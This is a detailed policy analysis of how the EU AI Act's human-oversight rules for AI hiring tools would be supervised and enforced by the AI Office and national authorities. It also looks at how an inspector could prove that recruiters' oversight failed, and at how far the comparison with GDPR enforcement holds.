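The European Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems instead of the national authorities. Under Article 75, as the European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026, the Office has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. It also has sole responsibility for systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

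National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions to the first group. These cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by financial institutions, police forces or border authorities. The exceptions do not include hiring tools.

Suppose three hiring tools use the same general-purpose model. The model's developer sells the first. An independent software firm pays for access to the model and sells the second. A retail chain builds the third for its own recruitment, which makes the chain both provider and deployer. A fourth tool ranks candidates inside a very large platform, such as LinkedIn.

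| Hiring tool | Who supervises the provider's design for oversight (Article 14) | Who supervises an outside employer's staffing of oversight (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the model's developer | AI Office | National authority |
| Sold by an independent firm using the model | National authority | National authority |
| Built by the employer on the model | National authority | National authority (the employer is also the provider) |
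| Part of a very large platform | AI Office | National authority |

The last column is the same throughout because the AI Office's powers cover only deployers that are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. All other deployers "should remain subject to national supervision and enforcement", according to the recitals. National authorities will therefore be responsible, at almost every employer in Europe, for enforcing the duty to give recruiters the competence, training and authority to overrule a ranking.

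Which authority supervises a provider depends on corporate ownership, which has little to do with how a tool works. The first and second tools could be nearly identical. If the model's developer bought the independent firm, supervision of the second tool's design would move to Brussels even if its code stayed the same. An employer might not notice the change, and a rejected applicant almost certainly wouldn't notice it.

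### When a case involves both

Suppose recruiters at a Portuguese employer accept every ranking from the first tool. They have had no training, and the tool makes scores awkward to change. The Portuguese authority can address the lack of training, but only the AI Office can address the tool's design.

The authority can ask the Office to examine the tool. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions the authority believes the company has breached, and give sufficient reasons for the suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. Since an employer may delete its logs after six months, the national authority would be wise to secure them before it makes the request.

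The request has to go through the country's single point of contact, the authority that represents it in dealings with the Commission and other member states. A country without one could have trouble using this route, although another provision, which doesn't mention a contact point, allows authorities to send requests to the Office.

Providers supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to the Office, which must pass the information to the national authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Dublin, the Office must tell an Irish authority about an incident in Portugal. The new rules do not expressly require the Office to tell the Portuguese authority, which would have to rely on the employer's own duty to report the incident.

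The Office also has many other tasks, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities that suspect a design fault may have to wait for an answer and then for an investigation.

### A tool on sale in several countries

The AI Act has no lead authority for systems under national supervision. If a Dutch firm sells its CV tool in five countries, any of the five national authorities can investigate it. Articles 79 and 81 set out what happens next:

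1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, at most 15 working days.
3. If the problem extends beyond the country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The company must correct the problem wherever in the EU it has made the system available.
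4. If the company does not act in time, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system on its own market and notifies the others.
5. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the others must take appropriate action on their own markets.
6. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the notification whether the measure is justified. If it is, the other countries must restrict the system too. If not, the first country must withdraw its measure.

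The last step is the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission makes the final decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, national authorities settle their disputes by voting in the European Data Protection Board. The AI Act's similarly named European AI Board only advises and coordinates, according to Marcelin.

This procedure avoids some of the problems of the one-stop-shop. In the dispute about Meta's contract, the other authorities waited more than three years for an Irish draft before they could object. Under the AI Act, an Austrian authority could investigate for itself and act first, and if the others did not object, that would count in favour of its decision.

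However, the fixed deadlines all come after the investigation, which was the slowest part of the GDPR cases, so an authority can spend years on its evaluation without missing one. It may also hope that one of the other four will do the work, since none of them has the main responsibility. Authorities can propose joint investigations, but these would help only if several of them had staff to spare.

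The safeguard procedure is also meant for faulty products, and poor oversight by an employer is not always a product fault. If a German authority finds that a company's recruiters have no real power to reject a ranking, Polish authorities do not have to examine the company's Polish subsidiary. The procedure does not settle fines either, so several countries could fine the same provider for the same design, although each must consider the fines others have already imposed.

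Marcelin reports that researchers expect this decentralised system to cause uneven enforcement. Schrepel (2026) makes a similar point in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, which maps national AI laws and bills since 2021. More than half of these apply the AI Act, so Schrepel sees the main test for the single market as differences in enforcement more than differences between national rules.

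### Complaints

The Commission expects complaints from individuals to be "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement" of the Act. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the infringement did not affect them. A trade union or a rival software company could complain about an employer's CV tool without first finding a rejected applicant. Under the GDPR, a complaint must concern the complainant's own data, and an organisation usually needs a mandate from the person affected.

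But Article 85 gives the complainant few rights after that. A market surveillance authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The AI Act does not require it to reach a decision or give reasons. National administrative law may add such duties, but they will differ between countries. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent and tell the complainant about its progress or outcome within three months. If it does not, or if it rejects the complaint, the complainant can take the authority to court.

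The SCHUFA case reached the EU's highest court because the complainant could challenge the Hesse authority's rejection of the complaint. The AI Act itself would give no comparable right to a rejected job applicant whose complaint was dismissed or ignored. She could still sue the employer for discrimination or complain under the GDPR, but neither would necessarily settle what Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act requires.

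Data protection authorities must handle every complaint, but market surveillance authorities can set aside weak ones and spend the time on a tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of people. This advantage will help applicants only if the authorities use the time that way.

Complainants must also find the right authority. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has opened a public tool for complaints about alleged breaches under the AI Office's sole responsibility. Whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models have separate channels. To complain about a CV tool, an applicant would have to know whether its provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. The notice that employers must give applicants does not have to include this information.

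Germany has made the Bundesnetzagentur the central complaints body for the AI Act, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. This should at least spare German complainants having to choose between national authorities.

### Access for equality and rights bodies

Equality bodies often have more experience with discrimination in hiring than product regulators do. Article 77 lets them and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain information and documents that companies must keep under the AI Act, if their work requires it. For example, an equality body that suspects a CV-screening tool of marking down older applicants could ask for the provider's test results.

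Under the Omnibus, they now request this material from the market surveillance authority, which must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The bodies and the authority must also cooperate and assist each other. A small equality body may find it easier to ask another public authority than to argue with a company's lawyers. But its access under Article 77 then depends on an authority that may be short of staff or not yet appointed. According to the recitals, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

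If the documents do not show whether someone has breached fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The test could be more useful than the documents, since few equality bodies could run one themselves.

Rights bodies also have a role when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority can consult them and, if it finds such a risk, must require the company concerned to remove it. This might cover a tool that meets every design requirement but whose recommendations recruiters accept without thinking. An authority would first have to show that the tool itself presents the risk, which would be difficult if its documentation were in order.

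Each member state had to publish a list of its fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Ireland named nine, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies*.

### Appointments after the deadline

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their market surveillance and notifying authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not yet put their choice into law.

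Progress remained slow. By March 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact covered only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those (Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia) still needed final national approval. In the latest count of full appointments, made by artificialintelligenceact.eu on 17 June 2026, nine countries had appointed both kinds of authority, twelve had appointed one, proposed a law or made an announcement, and six had appointed none. Germany and Ireland have since adopted their national laws, so the position has probably improved.

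A later survey looks more encouraging, but it measures something different because it includes bodies that do not yet appear on the Commission's lists. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 72 bodies with a role under the Act in 30 countries (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) by 1 September 2026, including 41 market surveillance authorities. It found laws, decrees or other primary sources for 60 of the 72.

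The figure of 41 may well be too low, since Ireland alone has named 15 competent authorities. More importantly, the survey lists the bodies governments have chosen but doesn't assess whether they are ready to work. A body can appear in a decree without having a budget, a complaints procedure or anyone who has examined an AI system.

The Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that fail to appoint an authority. The delay does limited practical harm until December 2027, when the oversight duties begin to apply. But an authority appointed at the last moment would have to hire specialists, write procedures and learn a new law just as the first complaints arrived.

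### Five national designs

According to Cabas Arráiz, about 20 of the 30 countries have spread enforcement across existing regulators and eight have concentrated it in one main body. The other two, Bulgaria and Iceland, had not settled on a structure. The contact points on the Commission's list in spring 2026 also varied. Three were communications regulators, and the others were a cybersecurity agency, a consumer protection body, a data protection authority, a new AI agency and a government minister.

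| Country | Design | Central body or contact point | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | One main authority | Bundesnetzagentur | National law in force since 29 July |
| Ireland | 15 authorities | AI Office of Ireland | Law signed on 21 July, office announced on 30 July |
| Spain | One main authority | AESIA, a new AI agency | Final approval as contact point pending in spring |
| Italy | Several authorities | National Cybersecurity Agency | Contact point on the Commission's list by spring |
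| Denmark | Incomplete | None on the Commission's list in spring | No national supervisor named by 6 August, according to Danish press |

**Germany** has given the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, a large and experienced regulator. The agency announced in a press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), that it was taking up its role immediately. It is also Germany's single point of contact, so companies and applicants have one obvious place to go, and the agency can build its expertise in one team.

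But the agency is also responsible for the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, and will probably soon supervise rules on political advertising. According to *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026), the federal government plans no additional posts in the agency's services and platforms area despite these new tasks. Moraht describes the gap between the agency's staff and its calculated needs as huge. Germany may therefore have a clear structure but too few people to staff it, at least for now.

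**Ireland** has taken almost the opposite approach, which The Irish Times (2026) called "spreading the burden widely". It named its 15 authorities in September 2025, and its government then described the country as one of the few fully ready to enforce the Act, according to Euronews (2025). That description was premature, because President Connolly did not sign the law setting up the central office until 21 July 2026, as the Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland’s AI Office appointed* reports.

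The new AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office, has a chief executive, Paul Byrne, and a board that includes two former members of the country's AI Advisory Council (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026). Its main job is to coordinate the other authorities, act as contact point and give them access to technical experts, although McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* describes it as, in effect, Ireland's AI regulator. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* confirms that several national bodies hold the market surveillance powers, and that the Irish law also provides for an adjudication process and administrative sanctions.

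An advantage of the Irish design is that sector regulators already know the organisations they supervise. It would be wasteful for all 15 to hire their own machine learning specialists, so much depends on how many experts the central office can lend them. The office will also have to make sure that no case goes unhandled because it is unclear which authority is responsible. The AI Act has no lead authorities, so Ireland's performance should matter less to the rest of Europe than it did under the GDPR.

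**Spain** created a specialised agency, AESIA, instead of adding to an existing regulator's work. Older duties are therefore less likely to crowd out AI supervision, but a new agency has to build its own relations with employers, banks and public bodies.

**Italy** shares enforcement among existing bodies, with the National Cybersecurity Agency as the contact point. A cybersecurity agency should have the technical skill to examine software, but judging whether a recruiter has enough authority to reject a ranking requires understanding how the employer organises its work. In hiring cases, Italy may need the knowledge of its labour and data protection authorities at least as much as the agency's.

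Gaps in supervision can persist even in a country with a strong public administration, such as Denmark. On 6 August 2026, four days after the Act's transparency rules took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not named a national supervisor, leaving Danes with no route for complaints. Denmark had passed one of the first national laws under the Act in May 2025, so the gap probably concerns the rules that took effect later.

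Staffing is harder to compare than design because national figures for AI Act work are scarce and officials often divide their time between several laws. Article 70, which DATUREX reprints, requires governments to give their authorities adequate resources, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. The GDPR has a similar requirement, but most data protection authorities have reported having too few staff.

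Better figures may come before the oversight rules apply. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on the money and staff of their AI Act authorities and assess whether these are sufficient. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, when most countries had few or no authorities in place. The next are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

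## How could a regulator prove that human oversight has failed?

An authority with plenty of staff would still need evidence. Suppose an inspector visits the employer in the earlier example, whose recruiters choose whom to interview with the help of a CV-ranking tool. She could check:

- whether the employer has documented its oversight, with a written procedure, a named overseer and training certificates;
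- whether the overseer can do the job, which takes a tool that allows changes, enough training to understand it, and the time and authority to disagree with it;
- whether the oversight changes outcomes, meaning that recruiters catch the tool's mistakes.

Documents are the easiest evidence for a regulator to check, but also the weakest. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring that oversight exists does not prove anyone carries it out.

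### What the law requires an authority to show

Articles 14 and 26 clearly cover the overseer's tools, training and authority. They are less clear about whether oversight must also change outcomes, because Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee "effectively" but requires the provider to enable this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the word "effectively" sets the legal test. They say a provider that warns recruiters about automation bias but never checks whether the warning works has not complied. They reject the narrower view that supplying the warning is enough. But that view has some support in the Act's text. A company could argue that a notice on the screen is proportionate for a tool that only makes recommendations, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

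The Commission touches on the question in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), under the draft, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. This suggests that the Commission cares more about a reviewer's real power than their job title, but a recruiter can have the power to overturn a ranking and never use it.

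The Act does not set a standard of proof, so national law will largely determine how certain an authority must be before it imposes a fine. The authority is in a better position against the provider than against the employer, because Article 16 requires a provider to demonstrate that its system complies if an authority makes a reasoned request. An employer only has to cooperate, so the authority may have to find the failure itself. The Amsterdam appeal court held Uber's lack of evidence against the company, but that was a civil case about access to information, and an authority seeking a fine cannot count on the same approach.

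One bad decision will rarely prove that oversight has failed. A recruiter who confirms an AI tool's wrong rejection may have trusted the tool too much, or may have read the CV carefully and made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and that re-enacting an employer's process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps.

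The inspector also needs to know what the right decisions would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers its tool fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails the provider's test. But the employer may still think the shortlist is fair, and the provider's threshold is not part of EU discrimination law. The numbers are also so small that inviting one more woman would make the rates equal.

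The problem is worse for individual applicants. In its hiring example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the later job performance of the people hired as one outcome to watch, but nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job.

### Self-assessment and the unfinished standard

Like most providers of Annex III systems, the maker of the CV tool assesses its own product and declares that it complies. The law professor David Restrepo Amariles argues, in the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, that self-assessment gives companies flexibility but may raise concerns about consistent enforcement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that provider discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the rules for AI agents. Makers of hiring tools have much the same incentives as providers of AI agents.

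A harmonised standard could make the oversight requirement more specific, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that standards on human oversight are in development. A tool built to such a standard would be presumed to comply with Article 14, so an authority trying to prove otherwise would start at a disadvantage. The presumption does not cover the employer's duties under Article 26.

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
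|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, open for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |

The first row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the second from CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the third from a page by DIN, the German standards body, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Companies therefore have a cited standard for managing quality but none for designing human oversight, a year before the rules for hiring tools take effect.

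The oversight draft covers many of the right subjects. Its contents list, which DIN has published, includes reviewing decisions afterwards, overloaded overseers, measures that the deployer carries out, and functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it.

The testing clause could matter most for enforcement. If the final version sets out how providers should test and what result to aim for, an inspector can ask for the results and compare them with the standard. But the draft covers both awareness and testing in less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is also aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it will offer employers less.

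The standard may become final without another round of changes. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, have decided as an exceptional measure to skip the formal vote on AI standards if the comment stage ends well. They will then deal with the comments only in the next version, so someone who asked for a stricter bias test in September 2026 may have to wait until then.

Until the standards are ready, national guidance can partly substitute for them. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to give companies practical recommendations in the meantime. A Spanish inspector could reasonably use it as a benchmark, but following it does not give a company a presumption of compliance.

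Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of checking oversight. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button" or a statement that the overseer has had adequate training. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many bad outputs they detect and correct. A company whose recruiters accept every ranking from a hiring tool could pass the checklist. The second method measures how well overseers catch and correct errors, but it requires specialists and money, and the results may no longer hold after the tool is updated or the staff change.

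They suggest combining a checklist with a practical test, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible for an authority with few experts. They also warn that without testable standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because a company can always justify its arrangements after the fact.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

An authority would benefit from knowing how often human review fails before it pays for tests. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that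 oversight works before they rely on it. The AI Act does not require such evidence from an employer.

The largest European experiment on hiring comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" one ignored both. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

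The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. Recruiters with the generic system picked applicants who solved 59.9 sums on average, compared with 64.8 if they had followed its advice and 59.1 for recruiters without any AI. The gap may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers did not evaluate it on separate data, but the professionals gained nothing from being able to overrule it.

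The overseers' independence did not prevent discrimination. The generic system still pushed their choices towards Germans and, less clearly, towards men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the main problem as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People overruled the fair system partly to suit their own preferences.

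Interviews with recruiters would give an inspector weak evidence of how they do their work. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. They also did not rate the fair system as fairer, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study by an American team, found far more deference to AI. In it, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations, choosing three of five candidates each time. The main candidates were about equally qualified, and names and club memberships signalled their race. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Earlier experience with hiring made no difference.

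Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast between the American and European results. If candidates are equally good, following the AI doesn't mean choosing a worse one, and each choice is easy to defend. An inspector who read the American participants' decisions one by one would find little to object to, and the discrimination would show only in the totals. The European professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand and had money at stake.

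Medicine provides the clearest measurements, because researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

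Training does not seem to solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound advice and the other advice with serious errors deliberately added. The second group did significantly worse. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the gap at 14 percentage points, with the first group at 84.9%. A training certificate therefore proves that an overseer attended a course, but does little to prove that they can catch an AI's errors.

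The work required to correct an AI also affects how well people oversee it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. If a CV tool lets recruiters confirm a rejection with one click but requires a written reason to reverse it, that design probably discourages corrections.

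### Where oversight worked better

Some of these experiments had more encouraging results. The very experienced radiologists still got almost half of the misleading cases right, while a system working alone would have got them wrong. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably. In the American CV study, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The fair AI in the European study removed the professionals' gender bias, even though they often ignored its advice.

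Following the machine is also often the right choice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably an odds ratio, since a probability can rarely rise that much). Wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people achieved without advice.

Automation bias also looks smaller in realistic conditions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Among the nine, the studies that also did this found much weaker effects. Many of the others used online workers who are paid by the task and have little reason to be careful.

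*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who had not. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the assessment, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. An authority can therefore treat the general research as grounds for suspicion, but to fine an employer it needs evidence from the employer's own recruiters that their oversight failed.

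### An invented case: 10,000 rejections

In a hypothetical case, an employer's CV tool rejects 10,000 applications. A reviewer spends an average of 20 seconds on each one, about seven working days in total, and reverses 100 rejections, or 1%.

This looks like rubber-stamping, but the same 1% could have arisen in very different ways:

| Situation | Tool's wrong rejections | Correctly reversed | Wrongly reversed | Wrong rejections that remain |
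|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful reviewer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Poor tool, reversals at random | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

A regulator cannot tell a perfect reviewer from a useless one by the reversal rate alone. Even a high rate would not prove that the oversight works. The professionals in the European experiment rejected nearly half of the strongest recommendations, with no benefit.

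**Review times** are the easiest further evidence to get, if the tool records them. An average of 20 seconds could mean that the reviewer spent 10 seconds on each rejection she confirmed and 17 minutes on each one she reversed. Ten seconds may be enough to see that an applicant for a nursing job has no nursing licence, but hardly enough to judge management experience. The inspector should therefore compare times for different kinds of rejection and check whether the reviewer opened the CV. Longer reviews would be only weak evidence that oversight worked, since the people in the American study had four minutes for five CVs and still followed the biased AI.

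**Planted errors** show whether the reviewer notices mistakes. The inspector could have the employer mix 200 made-up applications into the next 10,000. Each would plainly meet the job's requirements but appear to have been rejected by the tool. If the reviewer catches 150, her detection rate is 75% (margin of error about 69% to 80%). If she catches 20, it is 10% (about 7% to 15%). A 10% rate would also suggest that the 100 genuine reversals were only a tenth of the tool's mistakes, assuming those reversals were correct and the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones.

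The employer will dispute that assumption, so the test files should range from obvious to difficult. They should also be rare. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a reviewer would expect from a product on sale. If the reviewer knows she is being tested, she will probably be more careful than usual, which would make a poor result more convincing.

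The inspector can use **a blind second review** to estimate how many real applicants were wrongly rejected. She draws 500 of the 9,900 confirmed rejections at random and gives them to experienced recruiters, who see neither the tool's score nor the first decision. She mixes in some successful applications so that the recruiters cannot assume everyone was rejected. If they would have invited 45 of the 500, about 890 of the 9,900 applicants deserved an interview, with a likely range of roughly 670 to 1,170.

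But recruiters disagree with each other even without the tool. If two blind reviewers differ on 9% of the same files, a 9% difference from the original decisions proves nothing about the tool. The inspector should have at least two reviewers assess each file blind and count only the cases in which all of them would have invited the applicant.

The employer would find it hard to argue that its oversight worked if the reviewer caught only 10% of the planted errors, confirmed most rejections without opening the CV, and turned away hundreds of applicants whom two blind reviewers would both have invited. With a detection rate of 75%, the case would be much less clear, because the Act does not set a pass mark.

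Without a pass mark, a regulator could use a comparison. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends experiments that compare people working alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with or without the reasons for it. If recruiters recognise 80% of the qualified applicants when they cannot see the score and 10% when they can, the tool has evidently suppressed their judgement, and the two figures together would be stronger evidence than either alone.

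The same method can help to show whether the provider or the employer is responsible, when each could otherwise blame the other. If the detection rate rises sharply once the score is hidden, the provider's design is probably at fault. If it rises when the reviewer gets two minutes per case, the employer gave her too much work. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias has causes on both sides, although Article 14 mentions it only among the provider's duties.

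### Which records an inspector would find

Most of this evidence does not have to exist when the inspector arrives.

| Evidence | Does the Act require a record? | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the oversight functions, instructions for use | Yes, with technical documentation kept for ten years | Provider |
| Automatic logs of the system | Yes, for at least six months | Provider or employer, whoever controls them |
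| Who reviewed a case, and for how long | The reviewer's identity only for remote biometric identification; no express rule on time | Employer or provider, if the tool records it |
| Reasons for confirming or reversing a decision | No express rule | Employer, if anyone wrote them down |
| Overseer's training, workload and authority | The Act requires training and authority but prescribes no record | Employer |
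| Planted errors, blind second reviews | No | Nobody, until someone carries them out |

The logs may be less useful than they sound. CEN's draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning and to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log that meets this definition might show that the tool gave an applicant 41 points on 3 March without recording that a recruiter spent four seconds on the result. The draft's separate clause on the people involved in reviewing results applies only to remote biometric identification.

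The draft could also help because, if a possible harm is irreversible, it requires companies to keep the logs until they can identify the harm and its cause. But an employer could argue that rejecting an applicant isn't irreversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere, in which case only the six-month minimum might apply.

The inspector would have to ask for the rest. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions based on Article 14 that she could use, including whether more than one person reviews each case and whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptions. She can check some answers easily, for example by trying to change a ranking at a recruiter's desk.

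Planted errors and blind reviews require more cooperation from the employer. The Act has no specific rule on putting test files into an employer's queue, so an authority may have to rely on the employer's general duty to cooperate or on national law. The blind review also uses real applicants' data, so the GDPR applies to the inspection itself. An employer that believes its oversight works has a good reason to agree to these tests, since no other evidence would clear it as convincingly.

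Timing limits what the tests can prove. A blind review can cover old decisions if the employer still has the applications and the outcomes. Planted errors show only how recruiters work now, and their legal department may have warned them by then. If the logs are gone by the time an applicant complains, the inspector may be able to show that the oversight is poor today, but not that it was poor when the employer rejected her.

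## How far does the GDPR comparison hold?

The difficulty of proving a breach is one reason to expect little enforcement of the oversight rules. A more common reason is an analogy with the GDPR:

1. GDPR enforcement was slow and uneven because of certain features, such as its reliance on national regulators with too few staff.
2. The AI Act shares those features.
3. Enforcement of the AI Act will therefore be slow and uneven too.

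Zhou makes a version of this argument in a Stanford student paper that predates the Omnibus and compares enforcement under the two laws. Zhou expects the AI Act to have many of the GDPR's problems, above all inconsistency between countries, but is more optimistic about general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises, and about the Act's focus on the riskiest systems. The European Parliament's research service found that other researchers also expect uneven enforcement.

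GDPR enforcement was slow and uneven for different reasons. The longest delays were in Irish inquiries into very large companies, while Italy took about two years to inspect and fine two food delivery companies. Enforcement was uneven largely because of the authorities' own choices, since regulators with similar resources fined at very different rates. Without a bottleneck like Ireland's, AI Act enforcement could therefore be faster than GDPR enforcement but just as uneven.

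The third step also needs care, because enforcement of the AI Act could avoid everything that slowed the GDPR and still fail for other reasons. Under the GDPR, authorities rarely had to prove that a human reviewer had done the job badly.

### Which features carry over

| Feature | GDPR | AI Act | Likely effect, compared with the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| National enforcement | One kind of authority | Many kinds of authority | More uneven |
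| Expertise | Scarce | Scarce, and the work is more technical | Slower and weaker |
| Lead authority | Yes, in cross-border cases | None for systems under national supervision | Faster, less consistent |
| Typical target | Global platforms in the slowest cases | Mostly local employers, lenders and public bodies | Faster, with smaller fines |
| Checks without a complaint | Allowed | Allowed, and routine in product law | Stronger, if authorities have time |
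| Duty to decide complaints | Yes | No | Stronger or weaker, depending on the authority |
| Independence from government | Guaranteed | Weaker guarantees for some authorities | Weaker against public bodies |
| Withdrawal of a product | No, but authorities can ban processing | Yes | Stronger on design |

National differences will probably be wider than under the GDPR, where the regulators all do the same job. Zhou contrasts Spain's single authority with a Finnish plan to use ten existing ones, including the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency. Fines could differ too. The EDPB adopted a detailed method for calculating GDPR fines only in May 2023, five years after the law took effect. Before that, the Irish authority took Twitter's revenue from its annual report, while the Norwegian authority estimated the turnover of the dating app Grindr from online articles. Zhou found no such method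 for calculating fines under the AI Act. Neither law obliges authorities to publish their decisions, so employers may not hear about fines they could learn from.

The authorities enforcing the AI Act will probably also be short of money and expertise, as data protection authorities have been. In 2022, 77% of data protection authorities considered their budgets insufficient. AI Act authorities need people who understand machine learning, discrimination and how an employer organises its work. A lack of expertise affects some duties more than others, because a generalist can check whether an application form mentions AI but would struggle to judge whether a ranking tool's design encourages automation bias.

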